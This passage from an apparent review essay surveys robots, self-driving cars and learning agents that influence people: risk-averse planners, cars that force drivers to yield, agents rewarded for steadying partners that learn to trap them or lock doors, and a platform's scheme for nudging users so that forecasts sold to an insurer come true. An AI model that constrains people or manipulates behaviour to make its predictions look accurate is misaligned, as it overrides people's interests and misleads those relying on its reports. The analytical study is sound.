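|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves regardless of the robot | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 0.9 | 6.3 | 19.7 |
| Both | 4.5 | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| Both, with a neural network as the model | 4.6 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The strategies hardly differ in the first row because the robot can learn how a person walks from anywhere in the room. In the second row, the risk-averse robot moved away to a distance where it barely affected the person. Its predictions soon became accurate, but only because at that distance it didn't need to know how the person would react to it. When Pandya and Liu tested the learned models on new runs in which the robot headed for its goal, the risk-averse robot's model was the worst and the risk-seeking robot's was the best.

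The study involved no real people. Its robot could gather new data at every step, unlike the agents in Depeweg and colleagues' simulations, but it still withdrew. Two features of the design help explain why. The robot planned only two steps ahead, so it could not take into account the later benefit of accepting some uncertainty now to understand the person. Its risk-averse strategy also included no reward for reaching a goal, so it lost no reward by keeping away. A robot with a delivery to make and a longer planning horizon might well have approached.

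The robot could also have herded the person, who always backed away from it. But it did not yet know how strongly the person would react, so going near them raised its uncertainty and made herding the risky choice. A robot that had already learned this would no longer have that reason to hold back.

### Cars that count on other drivers to react

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a self-driving car that plans how to influence other drivers. The car assumes that the other driver is good at maximising their own reward, which it infers from examples of human driving. It then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself, given how it predicts the driver will respond. It merges in front of a driver to slow them down, or blocks two lanes so that they take a third. At an intersection, it backs up slightly to get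 the other driver to go first. The designers did not program these manoeuvres explicitly, and a user study suggested that they work on people.

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows how changing only the car's model of a human driver changes where it merges. When the car models the driver as a moving obstacle, it plans conservatively and merges behind them. When it models the driver as someone who reacts, it merges ahead and relies on them to brake. The car maximizes its expected reward, so it pushes ahead without any risk aversion.

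Pushing can sometimes benefit the person. The car that backs up gives the other driver the right of way, and an overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes such cars as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. But the effect can fade with repeated interaction. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each encounter such a car 36 times. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver down, and early on it often succeeded. By the end, the online participants chose to pass it more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. People had learned to anticipate the car, while the car's model still predicted that they would give way.

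Sagheb and colleagues propose a robot that also models how people's responses change with experience. It chooses actions for their effect over the whole series of meetings, again maximizing average reward with no penalty for risk. In one simulation, the robot chased a person around a circle, earning more reward the closer it stayed, and learned to trap the person at the top. In another, the robot and a simulated person reached for objects on a table, and the robot got the person to choose the robot's favourite more often. In studies with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, this robot kept its influence over more than 25 meetings better than earlier methods did.

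The trapped runner is a clear case of constraining, because the runner is left with one position instead of many. A risk-neutral objective produced this outcome, so removing risk aversion could not have protected the runner.

### Asking in words and asking by nudging

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, let the robot ask the person what they want. The robot lists the things the person might want, drops those its predictor rates as unlikely, and works out the best action for each of the rest. If the best action is the same for all of them, the robot takes it; otherwise, it asks. For example, a robot sorting a carrot doesn't need to ask whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce" if both words refer to the same bin.

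The designer sets a limit on how often the right action may be missing from the robot's list, and can set another on how often the robot asks. The method uses 400 sample scenarios to find settings that meet the first limit with 99% probability. These limits constrain error rates, but the planner itself minimizes average cost, so its objective is not risk-averse in the sense of penalizing spread. If the designer allows very few errors and very few questions, no setting satisfies both limits.

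In a simulated task, a robot vehicle and a human-driven one each had to cross a room through one of five hallways, all too narrow for two vehicles. A robot that never asked which hallway the person had chosen succeeded in 59% of runs. The new method succeeded in 86% of runs and asked in 27%, while an earlier method, KnowNo, succeeded in 87% but asked in 58%. With a better predictor, the new method did just as well and asked in only 4% of runs. In a second simulated task, the robot reportedly succeeded in 86% of runs without ever asking, which is hard to explain because the version that could not ask succeeded in only 61%.

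In two sorting tasks with real robot arms, the robot still interrupted the person with questions in 85% and 87% of cases, compared with 93% and 98% for KnowNo. The people's wishes in these tests were drawn at random from a list, so the results don't show how long real users would put up with the questions. The method also assumes that people know what they want and can say so.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that can't ask another driver what they will do at an intersection, so it inches forward to see whether they let it through. The car learns about the driver's style or attention from the response, and tests with real users supported the approach. Like the 2016 car, this car is not risk-averse.

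Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, combine this kind of probing with CVaR. Their car is uncertain how aggressive the other driver is, so it estimates its safety margin, roughly the distance to a collision, and tries to keep the average margin over the worst 5% of cases above a threshold. The threshold rises with the car's uncertainty about the driver, and the objective also penalizes that uncertainty directly. Both effects fade as the car learns, so it gradually stops probing and drives on. The risk aversion applies to the safety margin and not to the return, so the objective penalizes a late arrival but adds no penalty for an unpredictable arrival time.

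Removing parts of the controller shows what each contributes. Across 2,880 simulated encounters, Wang and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version of the controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed CVaR threshold, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing without the adaptive threshold | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
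| Probing with the adaptive threshold | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The version with a fixed CVaR threshold had the fewest collisions, but it was the slowest and, on average, finished with the least information about the other driver. Risk aversion alone made the car hesitant, like the robot in the dense crowd. When the objective also rewarded learning, the car probed the other driver's behavior, completed more runs and took less time. All the drivers were simulated.

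A car that probes another driver to see how they will react also mildly pushes them. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra cost of probing is limited by how uncertain the car still is, but that cost covers only the car's own speed, effort, progress and safety margin, not the other driver's lost time. When the car learns that a driver is cooperative, it also learns that it can go first. In one merge they illustrate, their car was the only one of five to pull in ahead of a cooperative driver, and the other four merged behind.

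A robot can instead make it easier for people to tell where it is going. Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, studied the "sidewalk salsa", in which two people who meet head-on keep stepping to the same side. They penalized one learning robot for the collision risk that a simulated pedestrian perceived. They called this robot risk-averse, although the penalty depends on the pedestrian's perception and not on the spread of the robot's returns. The robot waited until the pedestrian was near enough to see its heading, then turned clearly to one side. Over 200 encounters, the pedestrian hardly had to steer or sidestep.

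The pedestrian's behaviour became steadier because the robot got out of the way, though restricting the pedestrian would also have made it steadier. A fall in the variability of people's behaviour therefore does not by itself show that a robot has restricted them. The pedestrian model had not been checked against real pedestrians, so getting out of the way may not have the same effect on a pavement.

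### What would make a risk-averse robot push

In these experiments, risk aversion was associated with yielding, hesitation and withdrawal, while the clearest cases of pushing came from robots that maximized average reward. This is only partly reassuring, because just one experiment, the small laboratory test, combined a penalty on variable returns with people who react, and it did not record who gave way.

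An invented example shows how the combination could go wrong. A robot and a person reach a narrow doorway together. The robot gets a return of 6 if it waits. If it enters, it gets 10 when the person stops and 0 when the person doesn't and it has to back out. These are the payoffs of the stag hunt, and the risk-averse robot again subtracts half the standard deviation from its average return.

| What the robot does and what its model predicts | Average | Standard deviation | Risk-averse score |
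|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Enters; 70% of people stop, whatever the robot does | 7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Enters at normal speed; 90% stop in response | 9 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Speeds up, at an extra cost of 1.5; everyone stops | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Speeds up; 2% don't stop, and a collision returns −50 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 3.2 |

If the robot's model predicts that 70% of people will stop whatever the robot does, the risk-neutral robot enters and the risk-averse one waits. This is the yielding that Nishimura and colleagues observed. Now suppose the model predicts that people react to the robot, and that everyone stops if it speeds up. The risk-neutral robot enters at normal speed, because 9 is more than 8.5. The risk-averse robot has the same objective that made it wait in the first case, but now it speeds up, because frightening people into stopping removes the variance.

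The choice reverses again in the last row, where two people in a hundred fail to stop and the robot hits them. Speeding up now scores worst, and the risk-averse robot enters at normal speed. It would do the same if everyone stopped but its reward included a penalty of more than 1 for startling them. So a reactive model makes pushing possible, but a risk-averse robot will push only if the model also predicts that pushing works reliably and if its reward counts little of the harm to the person.

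A planner can easily overestimate how reliably people will respond to it. The 2016 car assumed a driver who plans optimally, and Sagheb and colleagues' participants stopped yielding to a car whose model predicted that they would yield. In Nishimura and colleagues' simulations, a comparison controller that relied on people to do their share of the avoiding collided several times in all three recordings, because the recorded pedestrians did not avoid it. Risk aversion doesn't protect against this kind of error, because it penalizes only the variation that the model predicts, and a model that leaves out the people who don't stop predicts no variation in whether people stop.

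## Controllers rewarded for steady behaviour in others

In the doorway example, people's regular behaviour helped the robot only by making its return steadier. Two methods from reinforcement learning reward steadiness directly. One rewards an agent when its partner keeps to the same strategy, and the other when the agent's surroundings stay familiar. Both show what an agent learns to do when it is rewarded for steadiness in others, though neither is risk-averse in the sense used so far, because neither penalizes the spread of returns.

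### A reward for a partner who doesn't change

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can learn how to respond to them, but if the partner changes, what the agent learned no longer applies. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the agent should stop the partner from changing. In one example, a volleyball player steps back when a ball falls between them and a teammate. The teammate then knows to take the ball, and both have less to learn.

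Their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), assumes that the partner follows one strategy, z, during each interaction and may switch before the next one, depending on what the agent just did. The agent never observes z, so a neural network called the encoder estimates the partner's next strategy from the record of the last interaction. A second network, the decoder, uses that estimate to predict what will happen next and what reward the agent will get. The two networks are trained together, so the estimate captures whatever about the partner helps with these predictions. The agent then chooses its actions based on its two latest estimates.

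The stability reward is minus the distance between successive guesses:

R_stable = −d(z_j, z_{j−1}).

In most of the tasks the strategies fall into separate categories, and the distance is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. The total reward is a weighted average,

R_total = (1 − β)·R_task + β·R_stable,

with β = 0.5 in the main experiments. Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, not a coefficient of risk aversion.

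This reward resembles the variance penalty, but it ignores how much the partner's choice changes the agent's return. Suppose a partner picks one of two strategies independently each time, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Two successive picks differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the stability reward averages −2p(1 − p). The human term in the variance was p(1 − p)·Δ², where Δ is the change in the agent's return. The stability reward replaces Δ² with a constant. Hedging and asking work by reducing Δ, so they don't improve the stability reward. A partner who strictly alternates between two strategies is perfectly predictable but still gets the agent the lowest possible score.

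However, the formula measures the agent's guesses rather than the partner, so an agent might also score well by staying so far away that the partner's changes don't appear in its records.

In the driving task, the agent's car repeatedly overtakes a slower one on a three-lane road with an obstacle ahead in the middle lane. If the agent moves left early enough for the other driver to notice, that driver moves to the right lane next time. Otherwise, the other driver cuts into whichever lane the agent last used. SILI learned to pass early on the left and was the only method that avoided all collisions. With β = 0.5, the formula penalizes a change in the other driver's strategy at least as heavily as a collision.

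In the speaker-listener task, the speaker sees which of three places is the goal and sends a signal to the agent, which has to go there. The speaker keeps the same code if the agent passes nearby; otherwise, the code changes half the time. After about 250 interactions, SILI was detouring past the speaker, which kept the code the same and made it easy to learn. LILI, the earlier method that SILI extends, has a similar encoder but no stability reward. It found the detour after about 1,250 interactions, but gave it up after its task reward dropped. Other agents hedged by heading for a point midway between the possible goals.

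### Knowing the strategy instead of fixing it

Wang and colleagues also trained an agent with access to the partner's true strategy. If this agent does as well as SILI without influencing the partner, then SILI steadies the partner only to compensate for lacking that information.

| Task | What keeps the partner's strategy fixed | SILI compared with the informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chase around a circle, 3 positions | Agent finishes outside the circle | Similar reward; the informed agent had no need to steady the partner |
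| Reaching with a robot arm | Agent finishes with its arm raised | Similar reward; the informed agent had no need to steady the partner |
| Circle, any position | Agent finishes outside the circle | Similar reward; the informed agent steadied the partner too, with lapses that cost it little |
| Circle, 8 positions | Agent finishes outside the circle | Similar reward |
| Circle, steady position farther away | Agent finishes outside the circle | Similar reward |
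| Driving | Agent passes early on the left | Similar reward, but only SILI avoided every collision |
| Speaker and listener | Agent passes near the speaker | SILI earned much more |

The first two rows support the idea that better knowledge can replace constraining others, partly because of the tasks chosen. In most of them, the agent can do equally well against any of the partner's strategies if it responds correctly. In those tasks, Δ is zero once the agent knows the strategy, so all the damage from the partner's changes came from reducible uncertainty. In the car example, asking still left Δ above zero.

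The speaker-listener task is an exception because the informed agent knew the current code but still had to learn which goal each combination of code and signal stood for. The code could also change several times while the goal stayed the same, whereas SILI had only one code to learn. Knowing a partner's current behaviour can therefore replace constraining the partner only when the agent can also learn how to use that knowledge, which becomes harder as the partner's repertoire grows.

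In the three-position chase, varying β, the weight on the stability reward, showed that this reward causes the agent to steady its partner. When β was too small, the agent did not learn to steady the partner and did worse at the chase. At 0.4 and above, it did steady the partner. Its task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8, so a moderate stability reward also helped it with the chase. Above 0.8, it neglected the chase.

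Agents can steer others without being rewarded for making their behaviour steady, as the cars that influence drivers did. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to maximize their long-run average reward, taking into account how their actions affect what other agents eventually learn. The others may settle on one policy or keep cycling through several, and the trained agents get no extra reward just because the others settle. The trained agents earned more in the long run than agents that ignored the others' learning or looked only a few steps ahead.

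All of SILI's partners were simulated, and the researchers programmed them so that the agent always had some way to stop them from changing. An agent may have no way to do this with real people.

### Two tests with people

Wang and colleagues left the stabilizing of human strategies to future work. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) soon tested SILI on people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, who built a tower from them. The robot's reward was highest when the tower matched an order hidden from the person. For variety, the researchers told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends inwards. Each person built 35 towers with either SILI or a new method, RILI. RILI also infers the partner's strategy, but it uses more past interactions, keeps learning about each new partner and has no stability reward.

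SILI often pushed all the blocks to about the same distance. People then had no reason to prefer one block to another and built random towers, so the robot's reward kept fluctuating. RILI spaced the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the closest one first, and it learned to get all three groups to build the target tower.

People behaved more regularly with the robot that had no reward for regularity. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the stability reward, because RILI was also better at adapting to newcomers. The groups were also small, with about three people for each combination of robot and building rule. The test is better evidence that an agent with an incentive to make people steadier may lack the skill to do it.

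In a second test, reported in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), 11 people each chose one of five blocks, and a robot tried to match their choice without being told what it was. With LILI, the robot picked the middle block 86.7% of the time, although people chose it in only 33.6% of interactions. The uncertain robot was hedging, because the middle block is never far from the right one. People remained free to choose as they liked. With RILI, the robot matched their choices more often.

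### A reward for familiar surroundings

SILI's reward concerns one partner. A broader kind of reward covers everything the agent observes, including people. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, call their method surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning. During each run, the agent keeps a statistical model, p, of the states it has been in so far. Its reward for arriving in state s is

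r(s) = log p(s).

The agent earns more reward for familiar states than for strange ones. Over a run, it learns to keep the entropy of its states, or how widely they are spread, low. Because the model keeps updating, the agent can accept some surprise now to have less later. In one illustration, a robot exposed to changing weather builds a shelter. Building is new to the robot, but life inside the shelter varies little from day to day.

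An agent trained this way learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without any reward for the game itself, because a board that fills up looks unlike the earlier boards. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. Designers can also multiply the surprise reward by a weight α and add it to an ordinary task reward.

The surprise reward differs from a variance penalty in how strongly it rewards making an already steady quantity steadier. Suppose the agent models a quantity, such as a person's electricity use in a given hour, with a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average reward is then −log σ plus a constant. Halving σ always adds log 2, or about 0.69, whether σ falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.2 to 0.1, so the incentive to halve it again remains the same however steady the quantity becomes. A variance penalty with weight λ shrinks by 3λ in the first case but only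 0.03λ in the second.

Minimizing surprise does not necessarily make an agent cautious. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares learning in mice and artificial agents, reports that adding a reward meant to minimize surprise did not have this effect. The result is hard to interpret because the printed formula for the reward, −log p(s), is highest for unfamiliar states, so the agent was seeking surprise if the code followed that formula. To make the agent cautious, the researchers instead penalized states in which its estimates of future reward differed widely between actions.

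### Setting energy prices for office workers

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied the surprise reward to people's habits, but only in simulation. A controller sets the price of electricity for each hour of an office day to reduce what the building pays the utility. Workers compete for the lowest energy cost, so they move some of their use to cheaper hours.

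Its reward is

r = r_energy + α·r_SMiRL, where r_SMiRL = −Σ [ log σ_i + (s_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²) ].

Here s_i is electricity use in hour i, and μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of past use in that hour. The energy term is the logarithm of the building's cost. The printed formula omits its minus sign, which must be a mistake, since the controller is supposed to lower the cost.

Arnold and colleagues state openly that the surprise term rewards steadiness in people, because minimizing the controller's surprise is equivalent to minimizing day-to-day changes in people's energy use. They think this also benefits the workers, who can adjust their habits within a stable system instead of struggling to understand an unstable one.

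The controller with the surprise term reached its best performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 for the ordinary controller. Both ended with the same energy reward. Each step represents a day, so even the faster controller needed about 137 years of simulated training. Electricity use had lower entropy throughout training with the surprise term.

A weight of about 0.12 on the surprise term worked best. At 0.01 the term made no real difference, and from 0.25 upwards the controller did worse than the ordinary one and never reached the best energy reward. Arnold and colleagues suggest that weighting familiarity too heavily makes the controller less likely to try new prices.

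Even 0.12 gives steadiness a lot of weight. The same research group's *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Energy Pricing in Office Demand Response* (2021) models a ten-hour working day. If the code follows the printed formula, halving the day-to-day spread of use in every hour of such a day adds 0.12 × 10 × 0.69, or about 0.83, to the reward, compared with 0.69 for halving the energy bill.

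The lower entropy doesn't prove that the controller suppressed any of the workers' own variation. In the companion model, each simulated worker has a fixed baseline of use for each hour and responds to prices. If the workers here behave similarly, much of the day-to-day change in their use comes from the controller, which varies its prices as it learns. Workers' use will then be steadier under a controller that settles on its prices sooner, even if it hasn't restricted them. A simulation in which the workers had deadlines, meetings and sick days would be a better test.

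The new controller also moved electricity use into a peak just before the expensive hours. This doesn't raise the building's bill, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings had them. They blame what the simulation leaves out rather than the surprise term, and argue that a different reward could spread use over the cheap hours. They are right that the reward leaves out the harm to the grid. But the surprise term doesn't discourage the peak either. It compares each hour only with the same hour on earlier days, so a large peak that recurs every day doesn't count as surprising.

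Price signals can produce peaks in demand without any reward for steadiness. Many electricity companies charge less at night, and *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) calculated that if the cars in a charging pilot waited for a cheap period starting at midnight, the new peaks would be sharper than the old ones and sometimes higher. In one simulation listed in *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), the peak was 60% above the historical one when half of households had electric cars. The paper argues that simulations of home batteries overstate such peaks because they ignore how a rush of buyers raises the price. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) extends the argument to cars.

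The office peak could therefore have come from prices alone. If every worker receives the same prices, the peak is also homogenization, because people crowd into the same hours. The fall in entropy instead means that use changes less from day to day.

### Watching, hiding and trapping

An agent that dislikes surprise can stop whatever causes it or simply look away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, compared the two in a simulated world with an empty room and a room full of moving dots. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can freeze any dot it reaches. Its behaviour depended on the reward:

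| Reward | What the agent did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about things it can't see directly | Found the dots and watched them | Asking |
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | Often hid in the empty room | Withdrawing |
| Beliefs about the whole world that stay certain and unchanged (IC2, the new method) | Found the dots and froze them | Constraining |

Hiding from the moving dots doesn't help the IC2 agent, because it models what happens out of sight. In an illustration by Rhinehart and colleagues, an agent loses sight of a goat, goes looking for it and then builds a fence around it. A better model of the world led to more constraining here, whereas in two of SILI's tasks, an agent that knew its partner's strategy didn't need to constrain it. The rewards explain the difference. SILI's informed agent needed to know where its partner was only to do its task, while the IC2 agent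 is rewarded for keeping the world steady.

Rhinehart and colleagues also tested a milder reward for being certain about the current state of the world. It penalizes changes only when the agent can't predict them, so the agent could leave alone a person who goes home at five and six on alternate days. IC2, by contrast, gives a higher reward if the person always leaves at the same time. In a version of Doom, agents trained on the milder reward also learned to shoot monsters, though less successfully than IC2 agents.

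In another simulation, the agent could freeze a bouncing box or pin it against a wall. None of these simulations contained people, but Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such an agent may learn to trap or destroy living things if it is released among them without safeguards. They add that the agent might instead cooperate if it estimated that this would reduce its future uncertainty more.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of one decision-maker limiting another. Two policies take turns controlling the same simulated body. One is rewarded for leading it into surprising places, and the other for keeping surprise low during its own turn. The second policy first learned to retreat to a quiet room. When the first learned to go back to the noisy room, the second responded by locking the door. In the same worlds, ordinary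 SMiRL agents stayed in quiet rooms or turned to face the wall. Locking the door became worthwhile only when something kept undoing the retreat. People who keep interrupting an agent might likewise make it worthwhile for the agent to restrict them.

### When steadiness also helps people

Some of the steadying in these experiments would suit the people involved. In the driving task, both drivers benefit from a convention that faster cars pass on the left. In the robot-arm task, Wang and colleagues imagine a robot that serves food and then lifts its arm away to avoid intimidating the person reaching for a dish, who can still choose any dish. In both cases the agent makes its behaviour easier to read, much like the sidewalk robot that turned clearly to one side.

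The chase around the circle uses the same reward, but here the partner is trying to get away, and the agent steadies it by catching it. The stability reward leaves out the partner's interests, so it rewards a convention and a trap alike. Wang and colleagues checked that the partner's strategies were mostly equally good for the agent, but that doesn't show they are equally good for the partner. A driver may hardly care which lane to use, but an office worker with a deadline may have a good reason to use more electricity on Thursday than on Wednesday.

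Designers can change what the controller is rewarded for keeping steady. Berseth and colleagues point out that a surprise-minimizing agent's behaviour depends strongly on what it observes. Arnold and colleagues wanted workers to face a stable system, and could have pursued this by applying the surprise term to the controller's prices instead of the workers' electricity use. The controller would then have been rewarded for its own predictability, whatever the workers did. It might have learned more slowly, since it would have lost any increase in learning speed that came from steadier workers.

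An agent can also benefit from being hard to predict. Sagheb and colleagues gave their drone a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its objective. The drone switched at random between bold and cautious behaviour. People could no longer tell what it would do, and they gave way to it more often than to a drone without the bonus.

*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) instead let people control how an AI partner behaved in a shared workspace. People who could adjust its settings found it more predictable, more effective and more enjoyable to work with.

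## Platforms that can make their predictions come true

The office controller and SILI earned reward for steadiness itself. A company that sells forecasts of people's behaviour has a commercial reason to want steadiness, because steady behaviour is easier to forecast and accurate forecasts are worth more. If it also runs an app those people use, it can become more accurate either by improving its forecasts or by changing the behaviour. In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) analyse a strategy for changing the behaviour, which they call predict-then-modify.

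Their main example is a fictitious platform that wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurance company. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the platform's app while driving, and to forecast it seven days ahead. The sale then goes as follows:

1. The platform takes a forecasting model that it has already trained on past data.
2. It picks a sample of drivers, forecasts each one's app use and can send the forecasts to the insurer straight away.
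3. During the week, it changes the number and type of notifications each driver gets, so as to move their app use towards the forecast. A reinforcement learning program can do this if its penalty is the gap between actual and forecast use.
4. At the end of the week, the platform shows the insurer how accurate the forecasts were, and the insurer decides whether to buy more.

Drivers with a low risk forecast get fewer notifications and drive more safely, while those with a high forecast get more and become as dangerous as the platform predicted. The insurer wants fewer dangerous drivers, so the platform is working against its customer as well as against some of the drivers.

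The insurer also gets less accurate forecasts than it was shown once it buys them for drivers whom nobody nudges. Shmueli and Tafti point out that an ordinary A/B test, which compares two randomly chosen groups of users, is unlikely to expose the scheme because the nudged drivers end up in both groups. A better check is to ask how accurate the model was on data recorded before the platform made any forecasts, since nobody can nudge past behaviour.

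Shmueli and Tafti consider it likely that platforms do this, but they offer no evidence that any does. Their stated goal is to provide notation for studying the strategy. As a sign that platforms could do it, they cite a 2014 experiment on whether emotions spread through Facebook's news feed. That experiment did not test whether Facebook moved anyone towards a forecast.

### Which part of the error comes from people

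Let x be what the platform knows about a driver, f the true average app use of drivers with that profile, and f̂ the model's forecast for them. Without any nudging, the expected squared error is

σ² + (f − E[f̂])² + Var(f̂).

The noise, σ², measures how much drivers with the same profile differ from their average. The bias, f − E[f̂], is the gap between that average and the model's average forecast across many training samples. The estimation variance, Var(f̂), measures how much the forecast varies from one training sample to another.

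After nudging, Shmueli and Tafti's formula for the error is

σ̃² + (effect + bias)² + Var(f̂),

where σ̃² is the new noise and "effect" is the average change that the platform causes in drivers with that profile.

Suppose the platform measures app use in minutes per hour of driving, with a noise of 4, a bias of 1 and an estimation variance of 0.5. The error is 4 + 1² + 0.5 = 5.5. If the platform lowers these drivers' use by one minute on average and reduces the noise to 1, the error falls to 1 + (−1 + 1)² + 0.5 = 1.5, even though the model is no better than before. Cancelling the bias reduces the error by 1, and making the drivers differ less reduces it by 3.

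The formula can understate how much the platform can gain. The platform pushes drivers towards the forecast it issued, which depends on the training sample, but the formula leaves Var(f̂) unchanged, as if the effect on drivers did not depend on the sample. If every driver did exactly what the platform forecast, the error would be zero, but the formula would still give at least 0.5.

The noise term measures variation among people, and a platform can lower it without influencing anyone. If it learns which drivers commute on Fridays, whether from data or by asking them, some of what used to count as noise becomes part of the profile. If it instead lowers the noise by nudging drivers, those with the same profile become more alike, but the population as a whole may not. In the following invented example, half the drivers are city drivers and half are motorway drivers.

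| | City average | Motorway average | Noise in each group | Variance across all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudging | 10 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Nudged towards forecasts of 9 and 15 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| Nudged towards a forecast of 12 for everyone | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

With forecasts of 9 and 15, the bias is 1 for city drivers and −1 for motorway drivers, so the error falls from 5.5 to 1.5 in both groups if the estimation variance is again 0.5. Drivers within each group become more alike, but the groups move apart, and drivers as a whole vary more. A cruder model that forecasts 12 for everyone makes all drivers more alike. Shmueli and Tafti's conclusion that nudging can make behaviour more homogeneous therefore depends on how much the forecasts differ between people. If a profile is so detailed that it fits only one driver, the noise is that driver's own variation, and lowering it makes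 the driver steadier without making drivers more alike.

The platform has a reason to reduce variation in what people do because it minimizes average squared error, which already includes that variance. Risk aversion causes none of this, because the platform's objective has no penalty for variable returns. Setting λ to zero would therefore change nothing.

### Learning a population and steering it

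A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, a continuous graph of the outcome against the forecast must meet the line where the two are equal.

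A prediction can cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives examples of both. A bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. But a hospital that expects a patient to be readmitted may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether these predictions helped, because the readmission prediction looks wrong when the follow-up care works, while the prediction of death looks correct.

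The modern theory dates from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use. The model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average loss on D(θ). If φ is the model in use now and R(φ, θ) is the loss that θ would have on the data generated under φ, then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The term R(φ, θ) is the new model's loss on people as they behave now, and a firm lowers it by learning. The bracket measures how much the loss changes because people react to the new model. A firm that makes the bracket negative is steering people towards behaviour that its model predicts better.

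Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, compare a firm that only learns, and so chooses a model θ_SL, with a firm that also takes people's reactions into account and chooses θ_PO. They note that

PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_SL).

This follows almost from the definitions, since a firm that can steer is free to choose the learner's model. Their more informative result limits the gain:

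PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L·P.

L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. P is the firm's performative power, the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. A firm with no performative power gains nothing by trying to steer people, but a video platform with a lot of it could reward creators for consistent videos so that their audiences become easier to predict.

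Many firms retrain their models whenever new data arrive. Each round treats the data as given, so it doesn't reward the model for steering people, just as training on last year's departure times didn't reward an assistant for pressing its owner. Retraining can still change people's behaviour as a side effect. Under certain conditions, it settles at a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the behaviour it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change the model, even if another model would do better.

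Steering also makes it harder to learn about people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that are trained on a sample of people and then used on a whole population, when either group may react to the predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample act as predicted while the population acts against the predictions. An insurer risks this mistake if it judges its forecasts by a sample of people who have been nudged. The paper proves upper limits on the error, which become looser as more people react. It illustrates this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where a job centre gives training to people at high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centre assigns to training, the looser the limit on its model's error. Actual errors may be much smaller than these worst-case limits.

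### Why accuracy rewards favour sure outcomes

Suppose an event happens with probability p and a forecaster announces a probability q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected loss into two parts:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

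An honest forecaster who knows p announces q = p, which makes (p − q)² zero. The rest of the expected loss, p(1 − p), depends only on how uncertain the event is. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, while one of 0.9 or 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09. All three forecasts are honest, but a forecaster who can choose which one comes true lowers their expected loss by making the event more certain, in either direction.

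The human term has a constant in place of Δ², as in SILI's stability reward, so hedging doesn't help. Asking helps only if the answer reveals what will happen in the particular case.

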